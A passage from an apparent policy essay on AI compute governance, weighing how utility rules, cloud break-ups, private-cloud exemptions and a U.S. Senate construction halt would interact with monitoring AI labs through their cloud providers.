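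Utility rules might not stop the deal either. A provider that had offered other labs similar terms could still rent all the capacity to the first one that signed. A rule against common ownership might not apply to a minority stake such as Amazon's 9% of Anthropic.

### Where the designs collide

Breaking up the cloud companies could make AI labs easier or harder to monitor. An independent AWS with no shares in Anthropic would have less reason to ignore Anthropic's violations. But Ramzanali's proposal exempts private clouds, which a company uses only for itself, from separation. Google could sell its cloud business and keep separate data centres for Gemini, where no outside provider would see what it trained. Lawmakers could avoid this by still requiring private clouds to register.

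A break-up might also leave more providers, which would make it easier for a customer to split a training run among them.

Requiring cloud providers to serve everyone, as utilities must, is hard to reconcile with safety enforcement, because a provider acting for a safety regulator must sometimes turn a customer away. The law would have to list the grounds for refusal. If these were vague, a provider could refuse to serve a competitor by calling it unsafe, or a dangerous customer who was refused could claim discrimination.

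A construction halt would interfere with several of the other plans. The U.S. Senate bill makes no exception for a public cloud, which would be nearly impossible to fund under the bill's ban on subsidies after the halt. The bill also does not define "upgrading", so it might prevent a lab from moving its model weights to chips with better protection against theft or into a building designed to resist foreign spies.
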